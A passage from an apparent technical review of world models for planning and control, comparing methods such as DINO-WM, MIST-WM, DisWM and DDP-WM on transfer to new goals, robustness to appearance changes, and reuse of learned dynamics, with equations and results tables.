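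Zhang and Kasneci's model, TabWM, reads examples of earlier actions and their results in the current world, then predicts what a new action will change. They scored it from 0 to 1, counting a change as correct only if the model predicted the right type, place and value. Across 512 unseen worlds, the score rose from 0.016 without examples to 0.685 with 64 examples, with no change to the model's weights. TabWM has built-in information about how databases link records, and it trained on many worlds from the same generator as the test worlds. But it has no module reserved for the hidden rules, so it had to learn through varied training how to infer them.

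Zhang and Kasneci also tested how much it helps to know what the records mean. They gave the same examples to Qwen3-32B, a general language model with more than a thousand times as many parameters as TabWM. With 64 examples and arbitrary names for tables and actions, Qwen3-32B scored 0.407, compared with 0.687 for TabWM. Meaningful names raised its score to 0.527, but with those names and no examples it scored only 0.028.

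## Control experiments that change the goal and keep the world

Zhang and Kasneci changed the hidden rules of a world. If only the goal changes, the old transition model should still be correct, but the agent can use it only if someone can express the new goal in terms the model uses. Researchers have expressed goals as named properties and as pictures of the desired outcome, and the two methods have different weaknesses.

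### A reward written in named properties

Tamassia and colleagues start from DreamerV3 and replace its reward predictor, which nobody can edit by hand. In their version, which they call a neurosymbolic world model, a small network first converts the latent state into a probability distribution over a few named properties $s_t$, such as the agent's coordinates. A reward function written by a person then reads only those properties:

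$$p(r_t\mid z_t,h_t)=\sum_{s_t}p(r_t\mid s_t)\;p(s_t\mid z_t,h_t).$$

The first factor is the task, and a user can replace it without changing the second. The continue predictor works the same way. The properties don't have to describe the whole world, because the latent state still holds everything else the agent needs, such as the direction it is facing.

In a grid world where the agent earns 1 for reaching column $x_g$ and row $y_g$, the model predicts the column and the row separately, and the sum reduces to a product:

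$$\Pr(r_t=1)=\Pr(x_t=x_g)\cdot\Pr(y_t=y_g).$$

Suppose that after an imagined step the model gives column 4 a probability of 0.9, column 1 a probability of 0.05, and row 2 a probability of 0.8. If the goal is at (4, 2), the predicted reward is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the user moves the goal to (1, 2), the predicted reward becomes 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 without any new data.

Multiplying the coordinate probabilities can also give the wrong answer. If the model can't tell whether the agent is at (1, 1) or (4, 4), it gives 1 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each for both coordinates. The product then gives (1, 4) a probability of 0.25, although the agent can't be there. In continuous worlds, the model predicts a Gaussian for each coordinate and multiplies the probabilities that each coordinate falls inside the goal area.

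Tamassia and colleagues tested the model in five environments. Two are flat four-room grids (MiniGrid), two are three-dimensional versions where the agent sees only what is in front of it (MiniWorld), and the fifth is Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The named properties are the agent's coordinates in the first four and the boxes' coordinates in Sokoban. In the room environments, the agent trained with a goal in the top-right room and then had to reach the bottom-left one. In Sokoban, the agent had to push the boxes to new targets.

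The models were trained with three levels of supervision. Full supervision labels every state the agent visits during training with its true properties. Partial supervision provides these labels only at the centre of each room, or when all boxes are on training or test targets, so the labelled states include the later goals. The third level provides no labels.

The supervised models planned for the new goals using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures, without further learning. In the harder tasks, the agent started further from the goal or had to move more boxes. Each figure below is the percentage of nine episodes that succeeded, with three episodes for each of three training runs.

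| Environment | Easy: full / partial labels | Medium: full / partial labels | Hard: full / partial labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, small | 100 / 100 | 100 / 67 | 100 / 67 |
| MiniGrid, large | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 22 / 44 |
| MiniWorld, small | 78 / 89 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 67 |
| MiniWorld, large | 89 / 44 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Sokoban | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 67 |

Overall, the success rate was 75.6% with full supervision and 69.6% with partial supervision. The same search with a perfect simulator reached 79.3%, so errors in the fully supervised model lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points, and most failures came from the search. The reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, so a search too short to reach the goal has nothing to guide it. Each figure is based on only nine episodes, so differences between full and partial supervision in single cells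 mean little.

### Separating the structure from the labels

The agent can avoid this search by training a new policy inside the model. It adapted almost immediately to all five new tasks with full supervision. When supervision was partial, it struggled only in the large MiniWorld.

For DreamerV3, Tamassia and colleagues had to relabel the stored experience with the new rewards and train new predictors of reward and episode continuation on it, along with a new policy. DreamerV3 failed on all five tasks when the rest of its world model stayed frozen, and on all but the small MiniGrid when the whole model kept training. But it had also failed to learn the original task reliably in the large MiniGrid and in Sokoban, so its results in those two environments are weak evidence about transfer.

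The supervised models also had labels, which DreamerV3 lacked, so the variant without labels is a fairer comparison. Its properties can take on any meaning that fits the training reward, which allows symbolic shortcuts and prevents the user from writing a new reward for them. Tamassia and colleagues therefore gave this variant relabelled experience too, and it adapted to four of the five tasks. It had failed to learn the original task in the same two environments as DreamerV3, so it must have adapted in at least one of them.

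The structure therefore seems to help even without labels, but in a more limited way. It makes a model easier to retrain on relabelled data, though someone still has to work out the new reward for each stored observation. Swapping in a written reward requires the labels.

Adapting to a new goal may not depend on the model's structure at all. Researchers could give DreamerV3 the same labels and an extra output that predicts coordinates, while keeping its ordinary reward predictor. They could then write a new reward using the predicted coordinates and ignore the old predictor. The published comparisons don't include this model, but there are signs that it would do well. Tamassia and colleagues found that their supervised models performed just as well when image reconstruction no longer shaped the latent state, whereas DreamerV3 failed badly without it, so the labels are a strong training signal.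 *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) also finds that labels for physical variables improve the encoder, predictions and planning of a different type of model, particularly when data are limited.

The method is also limited to goals that the listed properties can express.

### Goals given as pictures

A picture of the desired outcome can specify a goal without a list of properties. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that predicting rewards makes a world model specific to its task, and they leave rewards out of training. Their model uses DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large collection of images, which divides a picture into patches and returns a vector for each. DINOv2 stays frozen while a second network learns from recorded behaviour to predict the next frame's patch vectors from recent frames and actions.

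To plan, the agent encodes the current image and an image of the goal. It searches over action sequences much as TD-MPC2 does, but scores each one by

$$C=\lVert \hat z_T-z_g\rVert^2,$$

the squared distance between the predicted final vectors $\hat z_T$ and the goal's vectors $z_g$. Changing the task means supplying a different picture.

Zhou and colleagues trained DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on the same reward-free recorded data and had them plan towards the same goal images. The table shows success rates in per cent, including on the block-pushing task Push-T. The last two columns give results for layouts and block shapes that were not in the training data.

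| Model | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T | New wall layouts | New block shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 | 82 | 34 |
| The same with one DINO vector per image | 96 | 58 | 60 | 44 | 64 | 18 |
| DreamerV3 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 30 | 76 | 18 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Every model in the table was trained without a task, so the comparison tests visual representations. It doesn't test whether models should be independent of the task, although the results are often taken as support for that. Keeping separate patches instead of a single vector raised success on Push-T from 44% to 90%, probably because the single vector loses the exact positions of objects. TD-MPC2's scores of zero are relevant to separation, because they show how much its latent state depends on the rewards it normally trains with.

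*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares planning with other ways of using data without rewards. The planning model, PLDM, learns its own encoder and predictor and scores plans by their distance to a goal image. The alternatives learn policies directly. Four are goal-conditioned, meaning the policy takes the goal as an input and tries to reach it. A fifth, HILP, learns both a space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states and a policy that can move in any direction in that space.

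One of Sobal and colleagues' experiments changes the type of task as well as the location of the goal. The agents had learned to reach places in two connected rooms, then had to escape a pursuer. For PLDM, the researchers reversed the sign of the score, so that the planner maximised the distance to the pursuer. For HILP, they reversed the direction of movement. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept further away. The goal-conditioned policies couldn't attempt the task because they can only approach a goal.

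PLDM also did best in mazes with new layouts, even after training on only five. All the methods could solve a single fixed maze, so the others' failures came from the change of layout.

On the original task, however, the policies were better when data were plentiful. With three million good training steps, PLDM reached the goal 80% of the time, compared with 86% to 100% for the other methods. When no recorded trajectory passed through the door between the rooms, PLDM's success rate fell to 34%. The goal-conditioned policies did worse, at 8% to 26%, but HILP still succeeded every time. A well-organised representation can therefore work for new goals without a transition model, at least if those goals are also places to reach. Planning was also about 100 times slower than running a policy.

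### What goal-image planners can do in 2026

*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) presents the general design behind these systems, in which a reusable world model predicts outcomes and a separate cost module evaluates them. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) is a large-scale example. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and a predictor then learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot video. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, planned from goal images, enabling robot arms in two new laboratories to pick up and place objects without further training.

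Later evaluations are less encouraging. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) compared planning with standing still, which scored 69, and with a known solution, which scored 90. Planning scored 75 with DINO-WM and 80 with V-JEPA 2-AC, so the models closed only part of a small gap. After further adaptation, they scored 82 and 84. In another set of 48 tasks, standing still solved 30, while DINO-WM solved 18 before adaptation and 23 after. Success rates for goal-image planners are hard to interpret without a standing-still baseline.

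In the same work, before adaptation, none of the 24 known solutions got a better score from DINO-WM than every plan the search had found. After adaptation, 15 did. More searching would not have fixed the original problem, because the model scored other plans better than ones that worked.

Distance between image features is also a crude measure of progress. A picture of the storage room with a blue square in the left corner includes the positions of all the triangles, so the distance penalises the robot for moving them even when their positions don't matter. A single picture also can't express "either corner" or "anywhere on the left".

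Even for simple navigation, *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) shows an example in which DINO-WM's score hardly changes around the correct plan, so the planner drifts. The paper trains its own model so that the cost rises steadily as a plan deviates from the correct one. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) also replaces raw distance with a learned cost. Such costs may improve planning, but they reintroduce a learned component for evaluating outcomes, which must also generalise to new goals.

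*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) measured how well a model's scores pick out successful plans when some candidates succeed and others fail. On Push-T, after a short search, the top-scored candidate succeeded in 68% of these cases and a random one in 7%. After a longer search, both succeeded in 79%. The scores had guided the search towards good plans but could no longer be used to distinguish the candidates that would succeed from those that would fail.

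Pretrained features do not always help. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) compared DINO-WM with LeWM, which learns its encoder together with its predictor. At the setting with the highest success on Push-T, LeWM reached 86% and DINO-WM 70%. On a cube task, DINO-WM led 73% to 68%. Most of this evidence comes from a few simple environments. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers currently evaluate planning with this family of models on Push-T and two navigation tasks, and that few report results on anything else.

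All these methods also assume that actions keep the same effects. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) changed those effects, for example by rotating the direction of movement or changing its size. DINO-WM's success on Push-T fell from 78% to 54% on one set of changes and to 22% on a harder set. A method that estimates the change and corrects the actions raised success to 72% and 68%, respectively, without retraining the world model. A small shift in the dynamics can therefore make a frozen model perform poorly even when most of what it learned is still valid.

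### When the designer already knows the physics

The perfect simulator in Tamassia and colleagues' experiments removed model errors from planning. In *World-Task Factorization for Robot Learning*, Sebastián, Pfisterer and colleagues (2026) go further and build the whole controller around physics that the designer supplies. They divide a robot's policy into world parameters, such as the geometry of its arm and the properties of its sensors, and task parameters, such as which goal to pursue first. The world parameters stay the same when the task changes. Sebastián and colleagues argue that designers should make this division before any other.

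Their theoretical argument compares classes of models by their *evidence*, the probability a class gives to the data when averaged over all the parameter settings it allows:

$$P(D\mid M)=\int P(D\mid\theta,M)\,P(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta.$$

A class that allows many settings spreads its bets. If only a few of them fit the data, the average is low even when the best one fits very well. Approximately, the evidence is the likelihood of the best setting multiplied by the fraction of the prior range that fits the data. Sebastián and colleagues compare their divided class (w/t) with an undivided network trained end to end (e2e):

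$$\log\frac{P(D\mid M_{w/t})}{P(D\mid M_{e2e})}\approx\log\frac{V_{e2e}}{V_{world}V_{task}}+\big[\ell^*_{w/t}-\ell^*_{e2e}\big].$$

Each $V$ is the range of settings allowed in advance, and $\ell^*$ is the log-likelihood of the best fit. If the designer knows the physics, $V_{world}$ is about 1, and the first term strongly favours the divided class.

For example, suppose there are 100 possible settings for the physics and 10 for the task, and only one of each fits the data. An undivided model must consider 1,000 combinations, so it is penalised by a factor of 1/1,000. A model with the correct physics built in is penalised by only 1/10. But a divided model that has to learn the physics is penalised by 1/100 × 1/10, the same as the undivided one. For a single task, then, the gain comes from knowing the physics, not from dividing the model. With five tasks, the division itself helps because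 the model can learn the physics once and reuse it. Its factor is $1/100\times(1/10)^5=10^{-7}$, compared with $10^{-15}$ for an undivided model that starts afresh each time.

The formula also leaves out how many settings fit the data. A large network usually has many, which partly offsets its penalty. Sebastián and colleagues describe their argument as a motivation under stated assumptions, including a complete analytical description of the world.

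In their system, a graph of estimators tracks quantities such as positions and distances, and known equations link them. For each goal, the graph computes directions the robot could move to make progress. A small learned network then chooses among these directions or weights them, without updating the physics. Training uses either rewards or demonstrations.

| Problem | What the network has to decide | Test beyond the training range | Success on real robots |
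|---|---|---|---|
| A drone and a ground robot collect targets | Which target to approach | 10 targets after training on at most 6: performance 5% lower | 8 of 8 with rewards, 8 of 8 with demonstrations |
| Two arms hand over an object around an obstacle | Which of seven directions each arm follows | Up to 4 obstacles after training on 1: still performs well | 9 of 10 |
| Robots hold down plates to open a door for one another | Who holds a plate and who crosses | 6 robots after training on at most 4: more than half of the stages completed | 4 of 4 with rewards, 3 of 4 with demonstrations |

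In simulation, four types of end-to-end network scored close to zero on all three problems. The same physics without the learned part did about as well as the full system at collecting targets, where simple rules are nearly optimal, but far worse on the other two problems, so the system needs both parts. However, the end-to-end networks had to learn the physics from scratch and output motor commands instead of choosing from a short list of sensible directions. The experiments include no learned transition model, so they are only indirect evidence about world models.

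Sebastián and colleagues also give an example that doesn't fit the division. The best way to grip a hammer depends on its shape and weight, and on whether the robot's goal is to drive in a nail or pass the hammer to someone. They have no general method for deciding where such knowledge belongs.

### Learning only what each task needs

In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue for a state specific to each task rather than a general-purpose one. Their position resembles value equivalence, but they also want to reuse what the agent learns, and they expect a smaller state to transfer better.

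They define the minimal state as the variables that directly affect the current reward, plus those that directly affected these variables one step earlier. If the storage robot has to bring blue squares to the left corner, the minimal state includes the positions of the blue squares and any red squares that lock them, but not the pattern on the floor. Stopping after one step could be a problem for planning. If a switch turned the locks on and off, it would affect the reward through the lock and then the square, so the definition would leave it out even though the robot might need to use it.

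The trained model, MIST-WM, only approximates this definition. It learns a DreamerV3 latent state and then a mask that gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. The masked state must predict the reward and carry information about the task, while a penalty keeps the mask small. The policy reads only the masked state. For each new task, the model fine-tunes its existing networks, adds 32 coordinates to the latent state and learns a new mask.

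MIST-WM also learns exploratory behaviours to gather its own experience, favouring those that reveal hidden differences. For instance, the robot can lift two cubes that look the same to find out whether they differ in weight. To test what the model had learned, Feng and colleagues trained small networks to predict the true properties of a simulated scene from the learned state. The table gives $R^2$ for these predictions, where 1 is perfect.

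| Property | MIST-WM | MIST-WM with random exploration | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Cube orientation | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Cube mass | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Gripper position | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Gripper openness | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Cube size | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Much of the advantage disappears with random exploration, so it can't come from the mask alone. The low score for gripper openness shows that the model can miss something that matters for grasping.

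On eight robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, MIST-WM averaged a 90% success rate after two million steps. DINO-WM, with a learned policy in place of its planner, averaged 76%, DreamerV3 41% and TD-MPC2 11%. IFactor also sorts latent variables by their relevance to reward but averaged 34%, so selecting relevant variables alone doesn't guarantee good results. On a simulated reaching task, TD-MPC2 did better than MIST-WM, scoring 916 to its 872.

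The transfer tests gave the agent new combinations of objects and skills, and some entirely new tasks. MIST-WM did better than the other models, and succeeded 89% of the time at pushing a coffee cup, although its training tasks included neither coffee cups nor pushing. But it practised for 230,000 steps in each new Meta-World task. The result shows faster learning, not zero-shot transfer, so it doesn't refute the claim that a general model lets an agent plan for a new goal immediately.

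The two approaches conflict over what the state should contain. Cube size is almost absent from MIST-WM's state but easy to recover from DINO-WM's. If the next task were sorting cubes by size, DINO-WM would already have the information, while MIST-WM would probably have to learn it. But in the transfer tests, removing the mask hurt MIST-WM more than removing any other part of its training objective. This is direct evidence against the idea that keeping more information always helps transfer.

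The conflict is smaller if the filter comes after the dynamics. MIST-WM places its mask between a shared latent state and the policy, so a coordinate that one task ignores can remain available for the next. An engineer could keep a general transition model and learn only a new mask for each task, although Feng and colleagues also fine-tune the transition model. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) instead adds an encoder to frozen pretrained features to filter out task-irrelevant information, and plans with dynamics learned in the filtered space. If the goal changed, the pretrained features could be reused, but the encoder might need retraining, and then the dynamics would too.

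## Control experiments that separate motion from appearance and background

The storage robot can also fail at a familiar job because someone has repainted the floor or moved a lamp. The rules about dragging and locks stay the same, but the images change, and so do the latent states the model computes from them. Researchers have tried three main remedies: a separate input for appearance, a penalty that encourages the model to encode different factors in different latent variables, and separate predictors for the main motion and the background.

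### How a new colour can change the plan

Suppose the robot scores plans by their distance to a goal image, as DINO-WM does, and the floor has a new colour that the goal image doesn't show. For simplicity, let each latent state be the sum of a part $m$ for positions and a part for appearance. If the new colour shifts the appearance part by $d$, a plan that ends at positions $m_T$ when the goal is $m_g$ costs

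$$\lVert (m_T-m_g)+d\rVert^2=\lVert m_T-m_g\rVert^2+2\,d^{\top}(m_T-m_g)+\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the choice. The middle term is zero if positions and appearance use separate variables. If they share one, a new colour can look like a movement. For example, if $d$ raises the variable for a square's position by 1, a plan that reaches the goal exactly has a cost of 1, while a plan that stops one unit short has a cost of 0 and is chosen. The model can keep the colour and still avoid this mistake if it stores the colour in a separate variable.

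In *stable-worldmodel*, mild visual changes alone sharply reduced most models' planning success. *JEPA-Bisim* found that DINO-WM lost an average of 21.5% of its original success rate in a maze with five new backgrounds.

*TaskSense* (2026) trains its model to reconstruct only image regions chosen for how well they help to infer the robot's actions, to avoid using capacity on the background. The model outperformed DreamerV3 on tasks with visual distractions and remained competitive without them.

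### A separate input for appearance

ContextWM (2023) was an early attempt to solve this problem by giving the decoder one frame of the video as context. The decoder can look up details anywhere in this frame, so it can copy a cup's texture even after the cup has moved. The network that infers the latent state doesn't receive the context frame. Training also penalises the information each new image adds to the latent state, which discourages storing textures that the decoder can get from the context frame.

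Wu and colleagues pretrained ContextWM on 193,000 videos of people handling objects, then trained it on simulated control tasks. They compared it with an ordinary world model pretrained on the same videos and given the same exploration bonus. ContextWM learned faster on five of six robot-arm tasks. Pretraining on the videos seldom helped the ordinary model, whose lead over DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, came mainly from the exploration bonus.

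This is good evidence that separation can help a model learn from varied videos, because both models had the same data. However, ContextWM also had some extra parts, including a second reward predictor that helps keep task-relevant information in the latent state. Removing that predictor or replacing the lookup with a simpler connection reduced performance, but both versions still outperformed the ordinary model.

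The benefit also depended on the videos and the task. For locomotion tasks with varied graphics, pretraining on laboratory recordings of human movement gave worse results than no pretraining. In simulated driving, ContextWM had only a small advantage over the ordinary model, perhaps because a single frame can't capture scenery that keeps changing.

### A penalty on mixed factors

In Disentangled World Models (DisWM), Wang and colleagues try to make each latent variable encode a different factor, rather than giving appearance a separate input. If the background changes colour, only a few variables should change, so the agent should have less to relearn.

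Training has three stages. First, a model without actions learns to redraw video frames and predict the next latent state, which has 20 variables. The videos come from DreamerV2 agents learning simulated tasks with changing colours, and each set contains a million frames. The training objective includes the penalty

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t\mid o_t)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big],$$

which measures how far the code for an image is from a set of independent standard Gaussians. This makes it costly to store information and encourages independent variables, although, as the impossibility result for disentanglement implies, independence alone doesn't determine the true factors.

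The second stage transfers this structure to a new world model by adding a loss that keeps its latent distribution close to that of the pretrained model. The weight of this loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so the two distributions can gradually diverge. Wang and colleagues argue that if they copied the pretrained weights instead, training on a very different task would overwrite the separation. The third stage trains the new model on actions and rewards, keeps the disentanglement penalty, and trains a policy in imagination.

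Wang and colleagues tested six transfers, including one from videos of a running cheetah to a walking task and one from a two-joint arm to a robot arm with seven action dimensions. The colours varied within a narrow range during training, then switched to a new scheme halfway through. DisWM performed best overall. A DreamerV2 model pretrained on distracting videos came second, but learned much more slowly when the videos and the new task were very different.

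Wang and colleagues also compared DisWM with newer models. The first two rows below show total reward per episode (maximum 1,000), and the last two show success rates in per cent.

| Test | DisWM | ContextWM | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running, after videos of a reaching arm | 817 ± 59 | 661 ± 49 | 662 ± 9 | 510 ± 15 |
| Humanoid walking, after videos of a simpler walker | 147 ± 85 | 1 ± 0 | 12 ± 17 | 1 ± 0 |
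| Closing a drawer with a new texture | 77 ± 6 | 37 ± 12 | – | 3 ± 6 |
| Opening a drawer with a new texture | 70 ± 10 | 23 ± 25 | – | 43 ± 25 |

The drawer tasks are the clearest test of robustness to a new appearance. The agents trained with a grid texture, then a wooden one, and were tested with a metal one they had never seen. On the humanoid task, DisWM did better than the others but was still far from walking well.

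DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 normally learn without video pretraining, and Wang and colleagues describe none for them here, so part of the gap between them and DisWM may come from DisWM's extra data. The pretrained DreamerV2 is a fairer comparison. DisWM didn't have the advantage of a larger model, since it had 5.8 million parameters in one comparison and DreamerV2 had 12.1 million. But a smaller model may learn faster, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of disentanglement.

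The ablations come closer to isolating the effect of disentanglement. On the transfer from walking to running, removing the disentanglement penalty from both pretraining and later training made learning much slower. Removing the transfer loss also hurt performance, especially early in training. These tests support both parts of the method, but only for one pair of tasks. Setting the penalty too low left the factors mixed, while setting it too high made the reconstructed images worse.

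Wang and colleagues also tried pretraining on videos from four different tasks before training on a cart-and-pole task. DisWM beat DreamerV2 in every case, but DreamerV2 had neither the pretraining nor the penalty, so the result doesn't show how much the videos contributed.

All these agents trained on the new task using that task's rewards, for up to a million steps in the control suite, so the results show faster learning, not zero-shot transfer. The old and new tasks also often had different bodies and dynamics, so DisWM mainly carried over a way to describe images, not knowledge of motion. Wang and colleagues leave backgrounds that change over time, such as a video playing behind the robot, for future work.

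### Separate predictors for motion and background

Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DDP-WM*, divide the prediction itself. Their main aim was speed. DINO-WM runs the same expensive computation on every patch of an image, although most patches hardly change from one step to the next. DDP-WM uses the same frozen image features but predicts them in four steps:

1. Each patch collects information from earlier frames, which helps the model estimate speeds.
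2. A small network reads all the patches and the action, and marks the patches that will change.
3. A larger network predicts the new features of the marked patches.
4. The other patches adjust their features using the predictions from step 3.

The last step is necessary because the image network's features for each patch depend partly on the rest of the picture. When a blue square moves, the features of the floor across the room change slightly, even though the floor's pixels stay the same.

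Splitting the task this way could cause problems with locks. A red square never moves, so the network in step 3 normally wouldn't receive its patch, and so the network in step 2 would have to detect that the lock keeps the blue square in place.

Yin and colleagues also changed how the planner scores plans. They used a cost mask, which restricts the comparison with the goal image to regions where the current image differs from the goal image.

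With the same data and main planner settings as DINO-WM, DDP-WM raised the success rate on Push-T from 90% to 98% and made 9.2 times as many predictions per second. A full planning decision took 16 seconds instead of 120. On the maze and wall tasks, DDP-WM's success rate was two percentage points higher.

The ablations on Push-T show where the improvement in success came from.

| | With cost mask | Without cost mask |
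|---|---|---|
| With background update | 98% | 90% |
| Without background update | 70% | 62% |

Without the mask used in its new scoring method, DDP-WM succeeded exactly as often as DINO-WM. Its higher success rate therefore depended on the mask, although separating the dynamics made planning much faster. DINO-WM could use the same mask, but Yin and colleagues didn't test this.

The background update raised success by 28 percentage points in both columns, but reduced the average prediction error only from 427 wrong pixels to 361. DINO-WM had 524 wrong pixels but planned much better than the version without the update. Yin and colleagues found that without the update, small changes to an action made the cost change erratically, which can trap the search in poor plans. With the update, the cost decreased smoothly towards a good plan. A model that simply copies the background can therefore make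 planning harder even when its predictions are more accurate.

None of these tests changed the appearance of the scene. The mask might fail under new lighting, because it compares pixels and could treat the whole image as different from the goal. It also ignores regions that already match the goal, so a plan that knocks a correctly placed triangle away may not receive a penalty until the robot compares the images again.

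### Separating the agent from other moving objects

DDP-WM treats whatever stays still as background, but other vehicles or a rolling ball can move independently of the agent. In *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to separate this movement from the agent's own. In a MiniGrid world with a randomly moving ball, they measured how much each kind of movement changed LeWM's latent state. The ball's movement produced 38% as much squared change as the agent's.

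FactorWorld learns from controlled comparisons. In each scene, a simulator combines four agent trajectories with four trajectories of external objects, giving 16 combinations. FactorWorld takes the output of a frozen image encoder and extracts one code for the static scene, one for the agent and one for external objects. Training penalises changes in the agent's code when only the external objects move differently, with extra weight on the largest changes. It likewise penalises changes in the external code when only the agent moves differently. Labels for positions and movements help both codes retain useful information.

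This training greatly reduced the interference in MiniGrid, but in two driving simulators the external code still changed more with the agent's trajectory than with the traffic it was supposed to represent.

For planning, one network predicts the agent's position, the goal and the walls from the full latent state. The separate codes then correct these predictions, and a search finds a short route on the resulting map. The corrections raised the average success rate in MiniGrid from 78.80% to 82.40% over five training runs, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is −0.56 to 7.76 percentage points, so the data are also consistent with no benefit.

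Another test makes it doubtful that the external code explains the improvement. Shi and colleagues replaced each episode's external code with one from another episode, and the average success rate was still 82.40%. Setting the code to zero reduced it only to 81.47%. The planner didn't seem to need the separate code for information about the ball, which it could still get from the full latent state. Shi and colleagues also don't report a version that adds similar correction networks to the undivided latent state, so extra training may account for part of the gain.

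The map and route search made a much larger difference. With the full latent state and no separate codes, they achieved 78.80% success, compared with 13.56% for a standard search over action sequences. On the driving tasks, where success was already close to 100%, adding the codes raised it by at most 0.44 percentage points.

An earlier experiment shows that a stable representation need not be useful, since a planner can consistently choose the same bad action. Shi and colleagues changed the external objects but kept the agent, the goal and the candidate plans the same. The planner chose the same first action in 40% of cases when it used the full latent state, and in 90% when it used only a code for the agent. But in a separate test, the planner succeeded in 6 of 50 episodes with the agent-only code, compared with 10 with the full latent state.

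FactorWorld also reached average success rates of 92% to 100% on four other control tasks, including Push-T. For these tasks it used extra labels and a different controller for each task, and the scores for other models came from earlier publications. The results show that the complete systems work well, but they are weak evidence about whether separation helps.

### When the background matters

A model that ignores the background may lack information its next task needs, as may MIST-WM's task-specific state. *CF-JEPA* (2026) separates features that the agent can control from those it can't, and treats the latter as irrelevant. This had a minimal to moderate effect on performance in clean scenes, and CF-JEPA was the only tested model that didn't collapse with visual distractions. In the storage room, however, the robot can't control the red locks, so a model that ignored them would fail to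 predict which blue squares can move.

The same problem can arise with colour. A model must ignore certain differences to be robust to a new appearance, but it may need those differences for a new goal, such as sorting squares by colour. DisWM keeps colour in the latent state, and FactorWorld keeps the full latent state alongside its separate codes, so neither necessarily loses this information.

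Moving objects aren't always distractions. Shi and colleagues give the example of a car merging into traffic. Another vehicle's braking gives little information about the agent's own position, but it may determine whether the agent can move forward. The other driver may also respond to the agent's actions, which FactorWorld doesn't model.

*World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) uses a description of the task to choose what the model perceives before it predicts any motion. This helps when several similar objects move and only one matters for the task. The model remained robust to moving distractions even when its dynamics model had trained only on clean scenes.

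### Robustness without a built-in separation

More varied training data can provide much of the same robustness. When *JEPA-Bisim* changed the backgrounds in 40% of DINO-WM's training data, the average drop in success on new backgrounds fell from 21.5% to 7.8%. With the paper's own filtering encoder, success did not drop on average. *AdaJEPA* (2026) instead updates its world model during use, which clearly improved planning under blur, noise and changed lighting.

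Pretrained image features help too. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) compared models on Push-T after changing how the objects looked. A model that divides the scene into objects did best, and DINO-WM, which doesn't, declined only moderately. Both use the same frozen image network, which seems to be the main source of their robustness. LeWM, which learns its own encoder, failed badly. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* gives some evidence that a compact state aligned with the robot's body can improve on pretrained features alone. When noise was added to the images in a lifting task, the quality of its model's predicted images fell by 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for DINO-WM, but this test didn't measure planning.

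The choice of training labels also matters. *PhyLatent* (2026) uses labels to make its latent state reflect physical quantities. On a cube task, its success rate was 18 to 20 percentage points higher than LeWM's after changes to the background or texture. But its performance deteriorated sharply on two other tasks. In one of them, the labels covered only the agent's position and left the rest of the scene unconstrained.

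In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, every model failed when the objects had new shapes. Shape is part of an object's appearance, and ContextWM assigns it to the context. But shape also determines where a robot's push makes contact and how the object turns, so a model that leaves shape out of its dynamics can't predict the result of the push.

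## Control experiments that reuse parts of the dynamics

If an engineer gives the storage robot a new arm, the robot has to learn how the arm moves, but red squares still lock other squares and a drag still moves an unlocked object. Only part of the transition model is out of date. A new job may also combine movements and objects the robot learned in separate jobs. A model built from parts could keep the parts that still apply, whereas an undivided model has to adjust as a whole. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether reusing parts helps, though not all of them give the undivided model the same starting advantage.

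### BRICKS-WM: two modules and a narrow interface

BRICKS-WM, in which Zhang and colleagues split the state into an agent part and a background part, first has to sort out which pixels belong to which. Two learned vectors, one for each part, compete for regions of the image over three rounds of attention. The decoder then turns the agent state into a picture of the robot, $\hat o^{ag}_t$, with a mask $m_t$, and the background state into a picture of the surroundings, $\hat o^{bg}_t$. It lays the first over the second:

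$$\hat o_t=m_t\odot\hat o^{ag}_t+(1-m_t)\odot\hat o^{bg}_t.$$

The mask is 1 where the agent covers the background and 0 elsewhere. The formula would work equally well with the agent and background swapped, so training also penalises large masks, on the assumption that the robot takes up less of the picture than its surroundings.

An interface network translates the robot's movement into the signal $u$, which has just four numbers. The background module gets information about the robot only through this signal.

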